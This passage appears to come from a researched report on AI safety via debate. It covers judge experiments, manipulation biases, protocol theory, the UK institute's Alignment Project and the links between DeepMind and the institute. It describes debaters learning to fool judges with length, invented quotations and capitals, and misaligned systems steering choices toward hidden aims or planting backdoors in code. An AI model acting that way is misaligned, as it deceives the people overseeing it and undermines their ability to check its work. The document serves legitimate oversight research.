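Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be used in low-stakes settings. They hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do safety research that helps with the later ones. They also suggest having the system propose many possible actions and debating them before it takes any. They think this might fix drift but would only partly fix the remaining errors.

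"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" states that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques". That seems right, because the exploration guarantee is missing, and even with one, the case would depend on judges who usually get the answer right.

### Testing the judges

DeepMind tested judges before it trained any debaters this way. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The study compared debate with a judge answering alone and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

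Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better. Without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 didn't improve significantly, and Gemini Pro 1.5 got worse. These models are outdated and nobody had trained them to debate, so the study is mainly useful as a warning that debate doesn't automatically help a judge who already has all the facts.

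Two papers from October 2026 tested debate on people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known points of science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in total. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic debate version, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. People who heard from a single consultant didn't improve. The best result came from combining several people's votes and giving confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

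Debate helped people, but they were still wrong about 40% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. The safety case requires judgments that are far more accurate than this.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't plant a belief first, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who uses a model in place of human judges would have to test that model separately, because it may not benefit from debate even if people do.

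Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied judging mistakes that a debater can cause on purpose. They staged 68 debates about who was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people judged one debate each. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative tactic: anchoring the judge on early information, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the tactic, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

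The 8.6 points may be an overestimate of the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, and only one side used a tactic. If both sides learned the same tactics in training, some of the advantage might cancel out. In both October papers, untrained people also judged a whole exchange, whereas a recursive debate would give judges one small claim at a time.

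Debaters learn tricks for fooling the judge without anyone telling them to. In preliminary runs of the DeepMind maths experiment, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting its turns to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. Even with a limit, when they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capitals. They think training with debate will probably lead players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

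Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the institute, also argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge, that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when their members make different mistakes, but can make verdicts worse when their members share a bias. Carro and colleagues found some support for this second effect among AI judges. When they required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

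### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes changing the debate protocol so that it can tolerate some wrong human verdicts. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. The new protocol therefore lets Bob choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the human answers with his own. Alice loses if her conclusion depends on a single human answer, because Bob can replace it, but the conclusion can survive if many different answers support it. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when no set of wrong answers up to that share could change the result.

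Bob can't write out a list of every question he would reject, so Irving uses a frozen copy of him, called Cliff:

1. Before the debate, the protocol saves a copy of Bob as Cliff.
2. It asks Cliff about a random sample of questions, to check that he doesn't reject more than the permitted share.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual. Whenever a question goes to a human, Bob may change the answer if Cliff rejects that question.

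The copy stays fixed so that Bob can't change his mind during the debate about which answers to reject. But this means Cliff must think through a great deal before the debate starts, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that. He also wasn't sure how much of the result would hold if the debaters had realistic limits on their computing power.

The harder problem is deciding which questions the share refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers could instead measure the share on the questions that debates produce, which they can observe. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong on a strange set of questions that debaters have chosen.

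Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could check ε without correct answers to compare with. Irving suggested that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. "This option isn't amazing," he wrote. It sets ε according to where progress stops, regardless of people's actual error rate.

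Dai also doubted that hard questions would have arguments robust enough to pass. The human answers relevant to any one question may cover only a tiny share of all possible questions. Bob could then overwrite all of them, and Alice would lose even if she was right.

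## The institute's debate agenda and its ties with DeepMind

On 7 May 2025 Benjamin Hilton, Pfau, Buhl and Irving published a research agenda for UK AISI's alignment team, which works on AI systems that might pursue seriously harmful plans outside human control. They planned to turn gaps like those in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues into problems that other people could solve.

### From gaps to research problems

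The team starts with a proposal such as debate and sketches the safety case a developer would need if the proposal worked. It picks out the claims that nobody can yet support and restates them, where possible, as problems in established fields such as complexity theory. Then it looks for experts in those fields who don't work on alignment, and funds them.

Hilton and his co-authors thought the field needed this because alignment problems depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. Researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect more important ones. They believed the list already had enough problems for ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

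They began with honesty because a deceptive system can hide whatever else is wrong with it. Developers could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm and use it for further alignment research with less fear of sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than most goals in alignment, and people can sometimes check it. Debate was a natural place to start because it is designed to reward correct answers and already had some theory behind it.

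The team wanted asymptotic guarantees, its term for proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough good human data, training time and model capacity. It thought tests on today's models might provide too little evidence about future ones, and that complete formal verification might be too hard. The prover-estimator theorems are an attempt at such a guarantee, but they assume that training reaches an equilibrium, so the agenda also includes gathering evidence that it will.

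Some of the other problems have little to do with debate. One, called "eliciting bad contexts", is finding inputs that would make a trained model misbehave. Researchers who study the insides of models could work on this without explaining a whole network, while debate researchers could assume a solution and continue their own work. The agenda also covers how far AI systems can safely automate alignment research.

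The team wanted to test prover-estimator debate with people and current models, and to build a dataset that shows whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice. It also proposed "sandwiching", which tests whether a person with AI help can match someone with more expertise. The team acknowledged that tasks people can supervise easily may also be unusually easy to align, so success on them could hide failures on other tasks.

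One commenter didn't expect debate to work but welcomed the agenda because many of the problems it covers would be worth solving anyway. That seems a fair defence of the method, since a better understanding of exploration hacking will be useful even if debate fails.

### Choices that a task leaves open

Hilton (2025) collected the agenda and five other posts in the series *UK AISI Alignment Team*. One of them, *Unexploitable search* by Pfau and Irving, deals with a problem that would remain even if debate rewarded only correct answers. Many tasks have several correct answers, and a misaligned system could choose among them for its own purposes.

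Suppose researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run first, and it gives sound advice but never mentions what they have overlooked. Or it writes a program that works but leaves an opening for a later attack. No single answer does much harm, but the harm can add up if all the answers serve the same hidden aim.

Developers could try rewarding randomness. If the system sampled good answers in proportion to their reward, it would have no freedom left for a hidden aim. But Pfau and Irving expect that training usually couldn't reach this ideal, and a model that falls short of it can look more random just by varying the names of variables in its code. They propose a game instead:

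1. Bob secretly chooses a test for "evil" answers.
2. Alice answers the task.
3. If her answer passes Bob's test, she wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that passes and scores about as well.

If 100 programs do a job equally well and Alice always supplies the same one, Bob can exploit its hidden weakness. He learns to choose a test that only this program fails, then offers one of the other 99 and wins every time. Alice does best by picking a program at random, because a test that only one program fails will then catch her only once in 100 tries.

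This doesn't get rid of the flawed programs. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one nearby with a similar score, so at least half of Alice's random choices will be good. They call this a weak goal, and the argument for it relies on both players having unlimited computing power. To make the game more practical, Bob could define his test with a short prompt to a language model. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so training wouldn't waste effort on that kind of randomness.

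A critic in the comments pointed out that if Bob can test for evil answers, he can also reverse the test and penalize good ones, which would push an Alice who had always behaved well into doing harm about half the time. The respondent argued that good answers should far outnumber bad ones, so an Alice who always behaves well is already close to random. The respondent conceded that the game probably couldn't prevent every backdoor in a piece of code. It might still stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden aim across many tasks, which is what matters most in a low-stakes context.

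The critic preferred to keep the model's answers close to what a careful human would write. That would directly discourage strange behaviour, but it needs capable humans to imitate, and the post is about systems that may be better at research than people.

The reply also described a convincing test of the game. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it on the game and measure how quickly the flaws became as rare as they were before the imitation training. Pfau and Irving left open whether the game would work for players with realistic limits on computing power.

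### Why a human judge may need two debaters

Another post in the series, by Irving and Simon Marshall, answers the question of whether debate needs a second debater. The well-known theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one untrusted prover can convince a weak judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The 2018 debate theorem needs two competing debaters to reach the same class, so the second one looks unnecessary.

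The one-prover proof turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). With 0 for false and 1 for true, these formulas give the usual answers. They also work for other numbers, so the judge can catch a lying prover by checking the formula at random values.

This doesn't work if part of the calculation is a human judgement. A lawyer can say whether a contract is misleading with a certain clause (x = 1) or without it (x = 0), but the proof might need her opinion of the contract at x = 7, and there is no such contract.

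Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A result "relativises" if it remains true no matter which oracle all parties have access to. Unlike IP = PSPACE, the debate theorem relativises, because the debaters only choose which way the argument goes and the judge only asks the oracle about ordinary cases. Irving and Marshall proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

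The same thing happens with NEXP, a larger class of problems. Two provers who can't talk to each other are enough when there is no oracle, even if they want to collude, but the known method with an oracle requires them to compete and cross-examine each other.

Their rule is loose because they didn't define exactly which results fail it. They also said it would be good news if someone found an exception, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. Passing the test isn't enough either, because the oracle model can represent the limits of human intuition but leaves out the limits of the AI debaters, and those limits cause obfuscated arguments.

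### The Alignment Project

The institute began funding outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

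By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. Later, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

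UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the call for proposals, opens with ten problems about debate protocols, most of them drawn from the weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. They include reducing the estimator's workload, finding a better definition of stability, and bringing back the counterarguments and cross-examination that the protocol had dropped. Another is to design a protocol that gives debaters no reason to hold back their best answers.

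One of the ten concerns arguments that are sturdy except for a single weak point. For example, Alice may have to restate the question in more detail before she presents her evidence, and a wrong restatement would invalidate everything after it. The institute suspects that such mistakes do less damage when they are accidental than when they are deliberate, so a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate ones might need less stability. The institute asks researchers to make that intuition precise.

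Another question in the call is whether debate could guarantee honesty when it can't guarantee correctness. The existing theorems give no guarantee for questions that debate can't settle, so the system could output anything in response to them. A guarantee of honesty would at least give people the system's best guess.

Li and colleagues showed that the corrected definition of stability matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already knew. This let them use existing tools for their own protocol.

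When the project launched, UK AISI said that many of the questions in the call were about debate because its researchers and their collaborators had worked on it, and warned applicants not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance. The awards cover a much wider range of topics. The three projects that the institute chose to describe are about an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses, the economics of incentives for AI, and more predictable training algorithms.

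In *How to Avoid Debate*, which received Alignment Project funding, Chen and colleagues asked whether a single prover could satisfy the rule that Irving and Marshall had proposed. Other researchers had already shown that this is impossible for computations in general. If a computation's result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues got around this by requiring that a small share of wrong answers not change the result. Suppose a computation uses a million human judgements and its result can change only if more than 1% of them are wrong. To fake the result, a prover must falsify more than 10,000 judgements, and a random check of 300 would find at least one false one about 95% of the time. The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the computation.

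Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a prover could lie about both the questions that came up and the answers. Chen and colleagues make the prover send checksums, short summaries of all the questions and answers, before the checking begins, so that it can't change its account to suit what the judge asks.

According to Li and colleagues, this tolerance for errors is a special case of the stability that their own debate protocol needs. So a protocol with only one debater still needs robust arguments. Chen and colleagues have another method that allows fragile computations, but it requires the oracle to have a simple algebraic form. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody knows how to convert a person's judgement.

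*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The Australian government department that funded the paper also backs the UK's Alignment Project, but the acknowledgements credit the department, so the paper shouldn't count as a result of the Alignment Project.

### How the institute and DeepMind are connected

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services back the Alignment Project. Google DeepMind is not listed as a backer, although UK AISI names Sydney Levine, a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, as an adviser to the project.

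The institute's closest connection with DeepMind on debate is that researchers from both co-wrote the prover-estimator paper and the February 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how much a judge has to read.

Researchers at each organisation also commented on the other's work. Buhl and colleagues thanked Brown-Cohen in the safety case sketch, and the prover-estimator paper thanks Buhl, Hilton and Pfau. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving thanked Brown-Cohen for discussion and thanked Zac Kenton, who led DeepMind's debate experiments, for detailed feedback. These acknowledgements don't make the sketch a DeepMind document or commit DeepMind to its conclusions.

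The two organisations also have a formal research agreement, which they announced on 11 December 2025. It provides for joint publications and for sharing models, data and ideas. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list three research areas for DeepMind:

- monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering
- AI's social and emotional effects on people
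- AI's effects on the economy

UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first and third, as "initial" areas. Neither list includes debate. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), a broader document from the same day, mentions joint research on AI safety in general terms. It is voluntary, has no legal force and runs for 36 months.

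Nothing in these documents rules out joint work on debate, but the papers predate them and don't seem to have needed an agreement. They were written by a few researchers who had worked together before Irving changed jobs. Relying on this small group made the collaboration easy to start but also vulnerable to any one of them leaving.

### DeepMind's unpublished experiments

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar gave few details of the experiments that took up most of the Amplified Oversight team's effort. They mentioned "various flavors of debate" and referred readers to a talk for the motivation. DeepMind's wider safety team was by then concentrating on methods it could soon use in Google's products, so the effort spent on debate suggests that the company still took it seriously. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the experiments were succeeding.

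The team had published a related study of people checking facts with AI help. Evidence found by an AI system helped them a lot. When they also saw the system's reasoning and confidence, they sometimes trusted it too much, and their overall accuracy fell. A debate judge is in a similar position, except that an opponent attacks the reasoning.

Some of the debate experiments have probably come out since the July summary, which doesn't include the maths study by Kenton and colleagues, for example. The October paper by Li and colleagues is purely theoretical.

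### Irving's departure and Resolution

In May 2026 Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave the institute for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, but would continue as an adviser. He had started out spending about 80% of his time on safety cases, but by the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest advising teams across the institute.

His new nonprofit launched as Sequent and was soon renamed Resolution. Its founders include Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the institute's alignment team, along with four people from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More of the alignment team's researchers were due to join them. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

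Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Resolution a $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full grant is roughly four times what the Alignment Project awarded to its 60 projects.

Debate is a small part of Resolution's plan. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work", and Resolution intends to pursue many bets at once. It groups debate with other methods of scalable oversight, and also plans work on learning theory, game theory, the study of models' personas and attempts to estimate what models know. It hopes that progress in one area will fill gaps in another.

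The most important gap for debate is between the equilibria in the theorems and what training produces. Resolution says debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, and hopes learning theory can show which ones are reachable. It doesn't expect to prove this for neural networks. Its proofs will make assumptions about training, and experiments will have to show how far real training departs from them.

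Irving and Pfau wrote the institute's 2025 agenda with two others, so the institute lost much of its experience with debate when they left. It still has Irving's advice and the projects it has funded. But if DeepMind's researchers keep writing debate theory with Irving, they will be working with a nonprofit in Berkeley rather than the institute.
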